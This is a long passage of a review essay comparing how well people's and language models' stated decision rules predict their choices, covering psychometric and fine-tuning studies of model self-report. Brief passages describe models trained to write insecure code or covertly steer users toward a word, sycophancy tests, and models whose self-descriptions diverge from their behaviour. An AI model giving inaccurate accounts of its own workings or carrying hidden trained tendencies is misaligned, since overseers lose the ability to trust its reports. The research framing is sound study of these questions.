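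Both the students' accuracy and their approach changed. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* reports that in the studies by Gluck and colleagues, about 80% to 90% of participants began by learning what each card meant when it appeared alone and guessing when several appeared together. They later moved towards combining cards. If someone switches halfway through 200 trials and says at the end, "I combined the cards," the statement is true of only the last 100. A researcher who fits one rule to all 200 may conclude that the person has little insight.

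The rule a student actually used is also harder to identify. Meeter and colleagues compared two ways of inferring students' strategies. One matches stretches of 24 trials to 14 simple strategies, such as "say rain whenever the squares card appears", to detect sudden switches between them. The other estimates a weight for each card and lets the weights drift. Both predicted the students' responses about equally well. A student who reported using only the squares card could therefore be right according to one analysis and only roughly right according to the other. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, analysed a modified version of the task and found that most young adults gave the cards different weights in a hierarchy.

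People again seem able to report how much weight they give each cue. In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado, Newell and colleagues re-examined earlier claims that people can do well at such tasks without insight into their own judgments. According to Meeter and colleagues, participants' estimates of how much each card counted resembled the weights in their choices, even though those weights changed considerably during the experiment.

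People are less consistently able to state a rule they have learned. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, 49 of 82 learners could state at least part of the rule in a task with shapes, compared with 22 of 80 in a task with strings of letters. However, these figures count only learners who could state the rule the researchers had built into the task. A learner who had memorised examples instead would fail this test but might still know how they had been answering.

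Economists can avoid some of these problems by asking for a rule precise enough to run. In Sonnemans's *Decisions and strategies in a sequential search experiment* (1998), bids arrived one after another and people had to decide when to stop. They practised the problem and writing strategies for it, then played 20 periods for money. In each period they made their decisions by hand, and then their written strategy ran on the same bids. A random draw decided which of the two results counted, so people had a reason to take both seriously. They could revise the strategy before the next period.

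If someone's written strategy is to accept any bid of at least 70, but they accept 62 when choosing by hand, the mismatch is obvious without a statistical model of their choices. The strategy was also written before the next set of bids, so it is a forecast rather than an after-the-fact explanation. However, people who have practised writing strategies may choose by explicit rules more than they otherwise would.

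People's stated plans can also distinguish between rules that usually predict the same choice. Suppose one person always holds out for 70, while another's minimum falls from 80 to 70 to 60. Both would stop if they received 75 in the second period. Kagan, Leider and Sahin (2021), in *Dynamic Decision-making in Operations Management*, therefore asked participants, "What value would make you stop in the next period?" In a later paper, *Sequential Decision Making*, they combined such questions with a maximum-likelihood fit. This increased, by up to a third, the share of people to whom they could assign a single rule.

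But the rules people adopted depended on whether they entered a number or chose from a menu, so asking for a rule may partly create it. Kagan and colleagues also found in the earlier work that the same person often used different rules in different problems. An accurate report of how someone searches for a flat may therefore be little help in predicting when they would replace a laptop.

A person's choices may not reveal every part of the rule behind them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in each round whether to cooperate. Each earns more in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who always cooperates and one who would stop after the other player's first defection make the same choices as long as the other player cooperates. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes an experiment in which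 people tried to infer players' strategies from records of such games. They correctly identified several kinds of strategy, but when the record fitted more than one, they tended to infer a strategy that punishes defection.

If a player has never been betrayed, an observer can only guess how they would respond. The player could say what they would do, and researchers can ask for the whole strategy, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) did in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. A self-report could add most to a record of past choices in this situation, but it is also hardest to check here, since the player may never have thought about betrayal until somebody asked. *The strategy versus the direct response method* raises a related worry that a hypothetical plan may be too "psychologically cold" to match what people do when the situation arises.

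### Choice blindness

The strongest contrary evidence is choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues found that people explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. These explanations did not differ in detail or confidence from explanations of real choices, so neither shows that a reason is true.

This is a serious problem for any explanation of a single choice, including those in the route experiment, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can report a rule behind many choices. Suppose a participant says of a switched photograph, "I liked her smile." The statement is false as an account of that choice if only the rejected face was smiling. But the participant may prefer smiling faces in general, and may have used knowledge of that preference to produce the reason. The experimenters didn't estimate how much a smile affected each person's choices, so they couldn't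 tell a false account based on a real preference from one that was entirely made up.

The home studies also presented named attributes in a table, whereas participants choosing between faces had to find their own words for what they liked. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it is less explicit, as it usually is outside the laboratory. The high accuracy for homes may therefore not carry over to choices between faces.

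Researchers could combine the two methods by letting people make 100 choices between homes, then showing them a record in which some choices had been reversed to make the kitchen look more important than it was. If people's reported weights followed the false record, they would be inferring their weights from what they believed they had chosen. If the reports stayed close to the real choices, people would have to be using something else, whether introspection or an existing belief about what they like.

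### What this means for the argument from people to models

Most people in the home studies could say what had mattered to them and roughly how much, but most misreported how they had combined those things. The argument's opening premise, that people's stated rules match their choices on average but with large errors for individuals, is therefore about right for the method of combination. It understates how accurately individuals report weights and simple cues, at least when the options are presented as a table. Even for weights, a good average doesn't show which individuals' reports are accurate.

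The other premise about people was that reports match choices because they carry information about the speaker's decision process. The best evidence is the deciders' advantage over observers, which is considerably stronger evidence than anything in the route experiment. But the observers' accuracy shows that part of the match doesn't require such information, and long-held beliefs about oneself could explain some of the rest. The premise is better supported for independent choices than for sequential ones, because the comparison between deciders and observers covered only homes and films.

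## What "on average" and "individually" mean for people and for a language model

If we reason from people to models, we should expect a model's stated rules to be informative on average but unreliable individually. "On average" can mean several things, and evidence that the rules are informative in one sense may not show that they are informative in another. It is also unclear what "individually" refers to for a language model, since one trained model can take part in thousands of conversations at once.

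### Four meanings of "valid on average"

Suppose 100 people each make enough choices for us to tell whether they follow the majority or the last person, and each also says which rule they use. Someone who calls these reports valid on average could mean any of the following:

- The shares match. If 60 people say they follow the majority, about 60 people do.
- People who report a rule follow it more than other people do.
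- The reports rank people correctly, so those who say they follow the majority most often really do so most often.
- Each person's report predicts that person's own choices.

Only the last of these is individual validity, and matching shares are very weak evidence for it. In this invented example, the shares match perfectly:

| | Follows the majority | Follows the last person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
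| Says "the majority" | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Says "the last person" | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of 100 people, 60 say they follow the majority and 40 say they follow the last person. The actual split is also 60 to 40. But 60% of the people in each reported group follow the majority, so a person's report doesn't help us predict which rule they follow. If we take everyone at their word, we get the rule right for 36 + 16 = 52 people, while guessing "majority" for everyone gets it right for 60. The same totals could also come from a group in which all 100 people describe themselves correctly, or from one in which only 20 do.

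Now suppose that 42 of the 60 people who report following the majority do so (70%), compared with 18 of the other 40 (45%). The totals haven't changed, but the two groups now behave differently, much as they did in the route experiment. The reports still predict correctly for only 64 people, four more than the constant guess.

Reports can rank people correctly and still be wrong about what each person does. Suppose three people say they follow the majority 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the true figures are 60%, 50% and 40%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every report is 30 points too high. We would expect the third person to side with the majority, but usually they wouldn't. When people are very similar, the ranking can be poor even though each report is nearly right. If three people follow the majority 70%, 71% and 72% of the time and report 71%, 72% and 70%, every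 report is within two points of the truth, but the correlation is −0.5.

The route experiment provides evidence about shares and about the difference between groups. Morris and colleagues came closer to testing individual validity because they scored each person separately. Many of the language-model studies described below instead test whether reports rank models correctly.

### Correlations between groups

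*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic warning against inferring individual behaviour from group figures. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare the percentage of people who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate in nine regions of the country. The correlation between these percentages was 0.946 across regions, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 across individuals.

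For people born abroad, even the sign of the correlation changed. They were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (0.118), but regions with more of them tended to have less illiteracy (−0.619). This can happen if immigrants settle mainly in regions where most other people can read.

Regional percentages depend only on the totals at the edges of a table like the one above, and many different sets of inner figures fit the same totals. Robinson called a correlation between group figures an ecological correlation and showed that it is usually larger than the correlation between individuals. It also tends to grow as researchers merge small groups into bigger ones. For race and illiteracy, it was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine regions.

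Self-reports can produce the same illusion. Suppose that in three buildings of 100 people each, 80%, 60% and 40% say they follow the majority, and the same percentages actually do. Suppose also that within each building, people's reports are unrelated to the rules they use. The correlation between reported and actual rules is then 1 across buildings but only 0.11 across the 300 people.

### When noise hides an accurate report

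Reports can also look worse than they are, because researchers have measured the behaviour badly. If both measures contain random error, the correlation we should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of report} \times \text{reliability of behaviour}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between individuals and not from error. Low reliability shrinks the correlation we observe between two measures, an effect psychologists call attenuation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, we will observe a correlation of about 0.4.

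Low reliability is common even in well-established laboratory tasks, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner found in *The reliability paradox* (2017). In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and almost everyone is slower when the word names a different colour. Because people respond so similarly, the effect is easy to reproduce but less useful for telling them apart. When Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, the reliabilities of the behavioural measures averaged about 0.45, while those of an impulsivity questionnaire were between 0.7 and 0.9.

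A single choice is a noisy measure of how often a person follows the majority. Suppose people follow it 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. One choice then measures a person's own rate with a reliability of about 0.05, compared with 0.50 for twenty choices and 0.83 for a hundred. Even if everyone reported their own rate perfectly, the reports would correlate only about 0.22 with a single choice. The route experiment scored one choice per person, so its correlation of 0.28 is compatible with quite accurate reports, though it doesn't show that they were accurate.

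A correlation corrected for noise estimates how closely reports would match behaviour if we could observe much more of it. The correction doesn't make a report any better at predicting a single choice.

Noise doesn't explain every low correlation either. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) collected results from large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations between people's questionnaire answers and their behaviour in tasks ranged from 0 to 0.20, and correcting for low reliability didn't always raise them. One explanation the paper gives is that people answer questionnaires about how they usually behave, while tasks often measure how well they can perform when they try. Someone could do well on an empathy test and truthfully report that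 they rarely pay attention to other people's feelings.

### What plays the part of a person

All of this assumes we know what an individual is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for a language model. One is the trained model itself, although it doesn't change during a conversation. Another is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. On this view, a conversation that involves more than one model contains more than one individual, for example when a system sends some questions to a standard model and others to a reasoning model. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers a view on which a single individual persists through the whole conversation.

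That debate is about minds, and we don't need to settle it to test predictions. We can treat whatever we want to predict as the individual, as long as the report and the choices come from the same one. The choice does affect what the two kinds of validity mean:

| What counts as the individual | Average validity | Individual validity |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Across many models, reports agree with behaviour | One model's reports predict its choices in new conversations |
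| One conversation | Across many conversations with one model, reports agree with choices | The report in a conversation predicts later choices in it |
| One sampled answer | Across repeated answers to one prompt, the mix of stated rules matches the mix of choices | The rule stated in an answer fits the choice made in it |
| An adopted persona | Across personas, those that report a tendency more strongly also show it more | What the model says in a role predicts what it chooses in that role |

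For someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model, it usually makes sense to treat the trained model as the individual. A study of 25 models is then like a study of 25 people, and a study of one model is like a study of one person, no matter how many times the researchers question the model.

If each conversation counts as an individual, the context window contains both the model's earlier choices and its stated rule. A later choice may match the rule because the model is continuing its own text, much as Ericsson and Simon's card sorters may have acted on a rule they had just stated. The rule would still be useful for predicting choices in that conversation, but it might fail in the next one.

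A sampled answer is hardly a stable individual, because it ends before there is a next choice to predict. Pairing a report from one conversation with a choice from another also creates a problem, because the software draws each answer independently. Suppose a model follows the majority in 60% of fresh conversations and the last person in the other 40%. In a separate set of fresh conversations, it says "I follow the majority" 60% of the time and "I follow the last person" 40% of the time. The shares match, but a report and a choice paired across the two sets agree only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, as in the invented table.

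Better self-knowledge could not raise that figure if both percentages stayed the same. The most useful report in every conversation would be "I follow the majority about 60% of the time", but that answer would earn no credit on a test that accepts only the name of a single rule.

The same language model can play the role of a cautious adviser in one conversation and a gambler in the next. A report it makes in one role may be accurate for that role but wrong for the other. Researchers therefore need to give the model the same role when they ask for the report and when they measure its choices.

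### Why asking again may not help

When 100 people describe themselves, one person's exaggeration can offset another's modesty in the average. Asking one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times, so if the model tends to exaggerate, averaging its answers won't correct for that.

Suppose the error in each report has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ reports contains $n$ separate errors and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of errors that may overlap, so the variance of its error is

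$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

With $\sigma = 20$ percentage points and 100 reports, the standard error is 2 points if the errors are independent and about 14 points if they are correlated at $\rho = 0.5$. In the correlated case, most of the reports add little precision, because ten would give a standard error of 14.8 points and no number could bring it below 14.1.

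People share errors too. None of the passers-by who judged Nisbett and Wilson's stockings gave the stockings' position as a reason for their choice, so averaging their explanations would not have revealed its influence. But people at least have different histories and habits, whereas repeated samples from one model come from the same network. If training has given that network a mistaken description of itself, every sample is likely to repeat the mistake. Averaging then gives a more precise estimate of the model's self-description, but that estimate may be no closer to how the model behaves.

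### What comparisons between models have found

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that 25 models from 17 developers gave very consistent self-reports, but that these had little relation to their behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras derived five broad tendencies from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses.

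Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, so asking each model another 30 times would have changed almost nothing. But the mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

The human ratings were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. By the attenuation formula, this limits the highest possible correlations between self-reports and ratings to about 0.55 to 0.78, far above what Contreras observed. Guardedness, or how cautious a model is, had the most reliable ratings, yet their correlation with self-reports was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

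Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for noise. But the confidence interval for the uncorrected figure includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Checking a model's self-report against another language model's ratings may be unreliable. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The self-reports and the model ratings may reflect a shared idea of what a responsive assistant looks like, and so contain some of the same errors. The evidence is thin, since the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test.

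These correlations are based on how models rank against one another, so they can't show how well any one model's report predicts its own choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in another set of 25 models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They rewrote 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as descriptions of the advice a model gives, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. They then built 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between an option that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

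The models rated their agreement with each statement and answered each scenario 20 times. Taubenfeld and colleagues based their main comparison on scenarios on which human annotators disagreed, because these had no obviously right answer that would override a model's general tendency. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models did often didn't show more of it in their advice.

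The result for impulsiveness is less damning than it sounds because the researchers wrote the scenarios as hard choices. A model could recommend the impulsive option in half of them and still be cautious in ordinary conversations. But this doesn't explain why the rankings failed, or why stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently go with advice that fitted it within each model. For several traits the relationship was negative, which the researchers interpret as a lack of any stable relationship. This comparison within a model is the closest the study comes to measuring individual validity.

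Their data also suggest that polling several different models would help less than polling several people. When human annotators split about evenly, a model recommended the same option in more than 90% of its 20 answers, on average. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten different models, agreement never fell below 83%. These figures are for advice, so they don't measure how far errors in self-reports overlap. But all 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness, which suggests that their self-reports also have a good deal in common.

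Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They compared eight models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to real user queries. Earlier research with people had linked these replies to particular values or personality traits. Within each model, two questionnaires on the same subject ranked the values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Correlations between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities averaged only 0.11 to 0.31.

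Questionnaire items often reveal which trait they measure, so a model can give the socially desirable answer every time. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide the trait, the answers became less consistent.

Their averages also combine models with very different results, so a poor average doesn't show that every model's reports are poor. For the larger Qwen 2.5 model, the four correlations between questionnaires and replies ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, while for the larger Gemma 3 model they ranged from −0.80 to 0.34. Each ranking contains only ten values or five traits, and swapping a few of them changes the correlation a lot, so it would be premature to call Qwen's reports trustworthy.

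*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with personality questionnaires and with tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people predict, which is about what chance would produce.

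This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it first appears. If models that called themselves agreeable were reliably less sycophantic, their reports would still help predict their behaviour, even though people show the opposite pattern. Han and colleagues also fitted a separate analysis to each model, comparing its runs under different prompts and temperatures. Two runs of one model may differ only by chance, and random variation in questionnaire answers can't predict random variation in a separate task. Even a model whose self-reports accurately described its usual behaviour could therefore fail this test.

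Their persona experiment avoids that difficulty because they deliberately changed what the models said about themselves. Instructions to be agreeable greatly increased self-reported agreeableness, but their effect on sycophancy was weak and depended on their wording. Instructions to be self-controlled raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking. If a persona counts as the individual, these reports mostly reflect the role the model was given and predict little about its behaviour in that role, at least on these two tasks.

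### Whether trait questionnaires are too broad

Defenders of self-reports can reply that the questions in these studies were too broad. Someone who says "I'm cautious" hasn't said which exit they would take, and taking the risky one once wouldn't make them a liar. Broad questionnaires also predict people's behaviour in specific tasks poorly. The mean correlation of 0.09 that Contreras found for models lies within the range of 0 to 0.20 that Dang and colleagues give for people, so it can't show that models' self-reports are less accurate than people's.

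Song and colleagues also gave the same materials to people, whose questionnaire answers predicted which ready-made replies they judged similar to their own thinking. However, this judgement is itself a kind of self-report, and the people did not have to write or choose a reply. The result shows that the questionnaires and the replies have something in common for people, but it does not show that people act in line with their questionnaire answers.

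Breadth is unlikely to explain all of the failures. Contreras asked about behaviour typical of chatbots and averaged the ratings over several responses from each model, which should make a general tendency easier to detect. Taubenfeld and colleagues went further and built each scenario from the statement it was meant to test. They kept a scenario only if three annotators all agreed that one option supported the statement and the other opposed it.

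A decision rule such as "take the option most others took" gives a definite answer in every new situation, whereas a statement such as "I recommend thinking before acting" doesn't specify when more thinking is worth missing a bargain. None of these studies asked models for a decision rule like the first. The wording of a question also matters a great deal. In the study by Contreras, the 25 models' rankings on general statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies (mean correlation −0.07), although both were self-reports.

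These studies are therefore good evidence against trusting a model's general description of its character, but only indirect evidence about its stated decision rules. Researchers could test those rules more directly by asking the model about the specific behaviour they plan to measure and recording whether the report and the choices came from the same conversation.

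## Reports checked against a rule that is already known

When people describe the rule behind their choices, researchers have to estimate the real rule from those choices, so a mismatch may come from a poor report or a poor estimate. With a language model, experimenters can design a rule, fine-tune the model on choices that follow it, and then ask the model what the rule is. They can also make the rule arbitrary, so that the model cannot guess it from general knowledge of what people like.

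### Training in a set of weights

Plunkett and three co-authors, including Adam Morris, who led the studies of homes and films, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They gave each of 100 agents, mostly familiar characters, a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

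Each agent used the textbook method of choosing the option with the higher weighted total. A weight of −80 on ceiling height, for example, would make Macbeth favour condos with low ceilings.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, every one in a separate context window. The researchers estimated the weights behind these new choices using logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights to choices between two options. The estimates correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had tried to teach. Because the models had not learned those weights perfectly, the researchers scored the models' reports against the weights they had learned.

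The researchers showed a model two options in a new context window that contained no earlier choices, so the model could not work out its weights from them. It had to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, as five numbers from −100 to 100, without saying which option it preferred. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each agent.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
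|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights never trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights never trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights the fine-tuned models learned. The correlations are near zero, so common sense about condos and refrigerators explains very little of the later accuracy.

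These correlations can be roughly converted into how often a model's reported weights would correctly predict its choices. If an agent's reported and actual weights correlate at $r$, and both sets of weights average about zero, they favour the same option in a share $1 - \arccos(r)/\pi$ of randomly drawn pairs. That share is 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and 77% for 0.74, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

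For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on the correct weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the training on reports never included the agents in the test.

The last two rows concern 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models chose according to what they already assumed about each character. Training on reports improved accuracy for these agents too, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. They may only have become better at turning a preference into a number on this scale. The models could also have used common sense to produce both the choice and the report, and the researchers did not check how well another model could guess the same weights.

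In addition, the new choices were still between options with five numerical attributes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. It found that training a model on records of what it had done could improve how well it predicted that behaviour, but the gains did not transfer broadly.

### Comparing the models with people

Plunkett compares the trained models' correlations of about 0.75 with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, and suggests that models report their weights about as accurately as people do. But the figures were calculated differently. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation across nine attributes for each person and then averaged over people. Each figure for the models is a single correlation across all 500 attributes, five for each of 100 agents.

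A pooled correlation partly reflects how well the reports capture differences between agents. Suppose a model reports the average of each agent's five weights for every attribute. Its reports would not show whether Macbeth cares more about ceilings or light. But the average of five random weights has a fifth of the variance of a single weight, so the pooled correlation would still be $\sqrt{1/5}$, or about 0.45.

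Pooling can also make reports look worse. If a model reports each agent's five weights correctly except for a constant added to all five, and this constant varies between agents as much as the weights do, the correlation for each agent is 1 but the pooled correlation is only about 0.71.

Neither pattern is likely, but the examples show we can't convert one kind of figure into the other without results for each agent. The paper doesn't give these results, though someone could calculate them from its published data. With only five attributes, each agent's figure would be even less certain than each person's was.

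The human averages also ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes, so it is too early to say that models match people.

The comparison with people matters less for judging a particular model. The correlation of 0.54 is already evidence of individual validity, because it is between a model's reports and its own choices in other conversations. But the study tested only two models, both from the same company.

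### Tendencies and simple rules

Plunkett's method builds on *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to have broad tendencies. One model learned to always take the riskier of two options, from examples that never labelled either option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example in which such a model, asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking".

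In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on models whose internals researchers can inspect. A model trained to make risky choices described this tendency correctly in all of its scored answers. A model trained to write insecure code was correct about its tendency in 82% to 85% of its answers. A third model, trained to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word, such as "ring", identified the target word correctly 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the word and the training method.

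Some of the questions offered only two answers, such as risk or safety, so a guess would often be right. But the researchers also applied the internal change that one kind of training had produced while a model answered questions about the other kind. Only about 10% to 22% of the answers then described the tendency in question, so training on risk doesn't simply make a model admit to whatever it is asked about.

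"Risk-seeking" is a general tendency, not a full decision rule, so we can't tell from it whether the model would give up a certain $50 for an even chance of $90.

An earlier attempt to get models to state exact rules mostly failed. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to label short strings of words as true or false according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For ten kinds of rule, the model gave the right label more than 90% of the time, even on inputs designed to mislead it, but it could not state the rule in any of 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds.

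Most of this work dates from June 2023 or earlier, and the failure now looks specific to GPT-3. GPT-4 did much better in the same study, stating 72% of the rules it applied best, although it had labelled examples in its context window and could study them as it answered. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the inputs and outputs of numerical functions, and the models could then describe the functions in words. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reproduced this with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, using functions such as $3x + 2$.

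A small model can learn to follow a rule without being able to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar when cooking. Training raised the share of dishes that left out all five from 4% to about 90%. Yet when Agarwal asked the model to list ingredients it would avoid, it named fewer of the five than before. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.16 with one training method and to 0.07 with another. Adding 20 examples of the correct answer to the 900 training recipes did not help.

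One likely reason is that training discouraged the model from writing words such as "garlic" at all, which would make it hard for the model to say that it avoids garlic. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of dishes for which the model named at least one of the avoided ingredients also fell after training, from 93% to 36% or 14%.

Agarwal also found that a model's list of the ingredients it would personally use predicted its cooking with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% from base rates. This doesn't show that the models that had learned to avoid all five ingredients could identify their rule but failed to list it, because the model in this test left out garlic only 19% of the time and so can't be one of them. Writing a recipe also consists mostly of listing its ingredients, so the model may have predicted its behaviour simply by doing the task.

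### A rule that fits and the process behind it

In these experiments, researchers know which rule they tried to teach the model and can estimate which rule its choices follow, but they don't know how it arrives at those choices. The psychologist Paul Hoffman identified this problem in studies of people long before language models existed.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used formulas to predict how judges would rate people from sets of test scores. Suppose that either of these formulas predicts a judge's rating $J$ from two scores, $X$ and $Y$:

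$$J = X + Y \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so the two formulas give the same result whenever the sum is not negative. No set of ratings could show whether the judge added the scores or used the square-root formula.

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct and useful, but it leaves out the crystal structure, which other tests can reveal. Hoffman thought a formula for someone's judgments was correct but incomplete in the same way.

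One of Hoffman's examples was a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained the method. The psychologist said that some scores worked in pairs, and that certain pairs mattered only when both scores were extreme. Hoffman built a formula from this account, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the scores did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. By his own argument, though, the success of the weighted sum doesn't prove that the psychologist was adding up scores.

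The same applies to the weights that Plunkett estimated. A model might compare the condos one attribute at a time, or favour whichever most resembled Macbeth's earlier choices, and a weighted sum could still fit the results well. The 2025 paper *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* makes a similar point about sorting objects by a logical rule. It found that some models learn to do this about as accurately as people, but they could be using approximations that involve no logic.

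Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see which process it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates that the answer is near 92. Another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

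Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of calculating an answer directly.

Claude's description is still correct as a decision rule, however. The school method and Claude's actual method both give 95 for 36 + 59, so someone who believed the explanation would predict the answer correctly. The difference between the methods matters only when something goes wrong. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model whose rough estimate is too high could get 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce.

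One clear case is enough to show that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. This case covers a single kind of problem in one small model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Whether reports and choices share internal structure

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs that a model's reports and choices depend on the same parts of the network. They repeated the experiment with 100 characters on Qwen3, a family of open models, training the models only on choices and measuring both reports and choices at intervals during training.

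All sizes of the model eventually learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), showed signs of learning to report its new weights. The researchers then adjusted the training settings for that model and compared two saved copies, from earlier and later in training:

| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weights in its choices and the trained-in weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
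| Correlation between its reported weights and the weights in its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had largely learned how to choose before its reports accurately described how it chose. By the rough calculation above, the earlier copy's reports would predict about 58% of its choices, and the later copy's about 81%.

Atkinson and colleagues calculated these correlations for each character and averaged them, so 0.83 is the same kind of figure as the human 0.80. But the 0.83 comes from a favourable case, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and picked the one that scored best on choices and reports together.

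The delay may also be specific to Qwen3. In the Gemma-4 models, accurate reports either developed along with good choices or did not develop at all. Even in Qwen3, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training when the model could write out its reasoning before answering.

The model processes its input through 64 layers in sequence. To find out what had changed between the two copies, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one group of layers at a time. The learned preferences appeared to be five or six layers earlier in the copy that reported accurately. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the information is available early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it.

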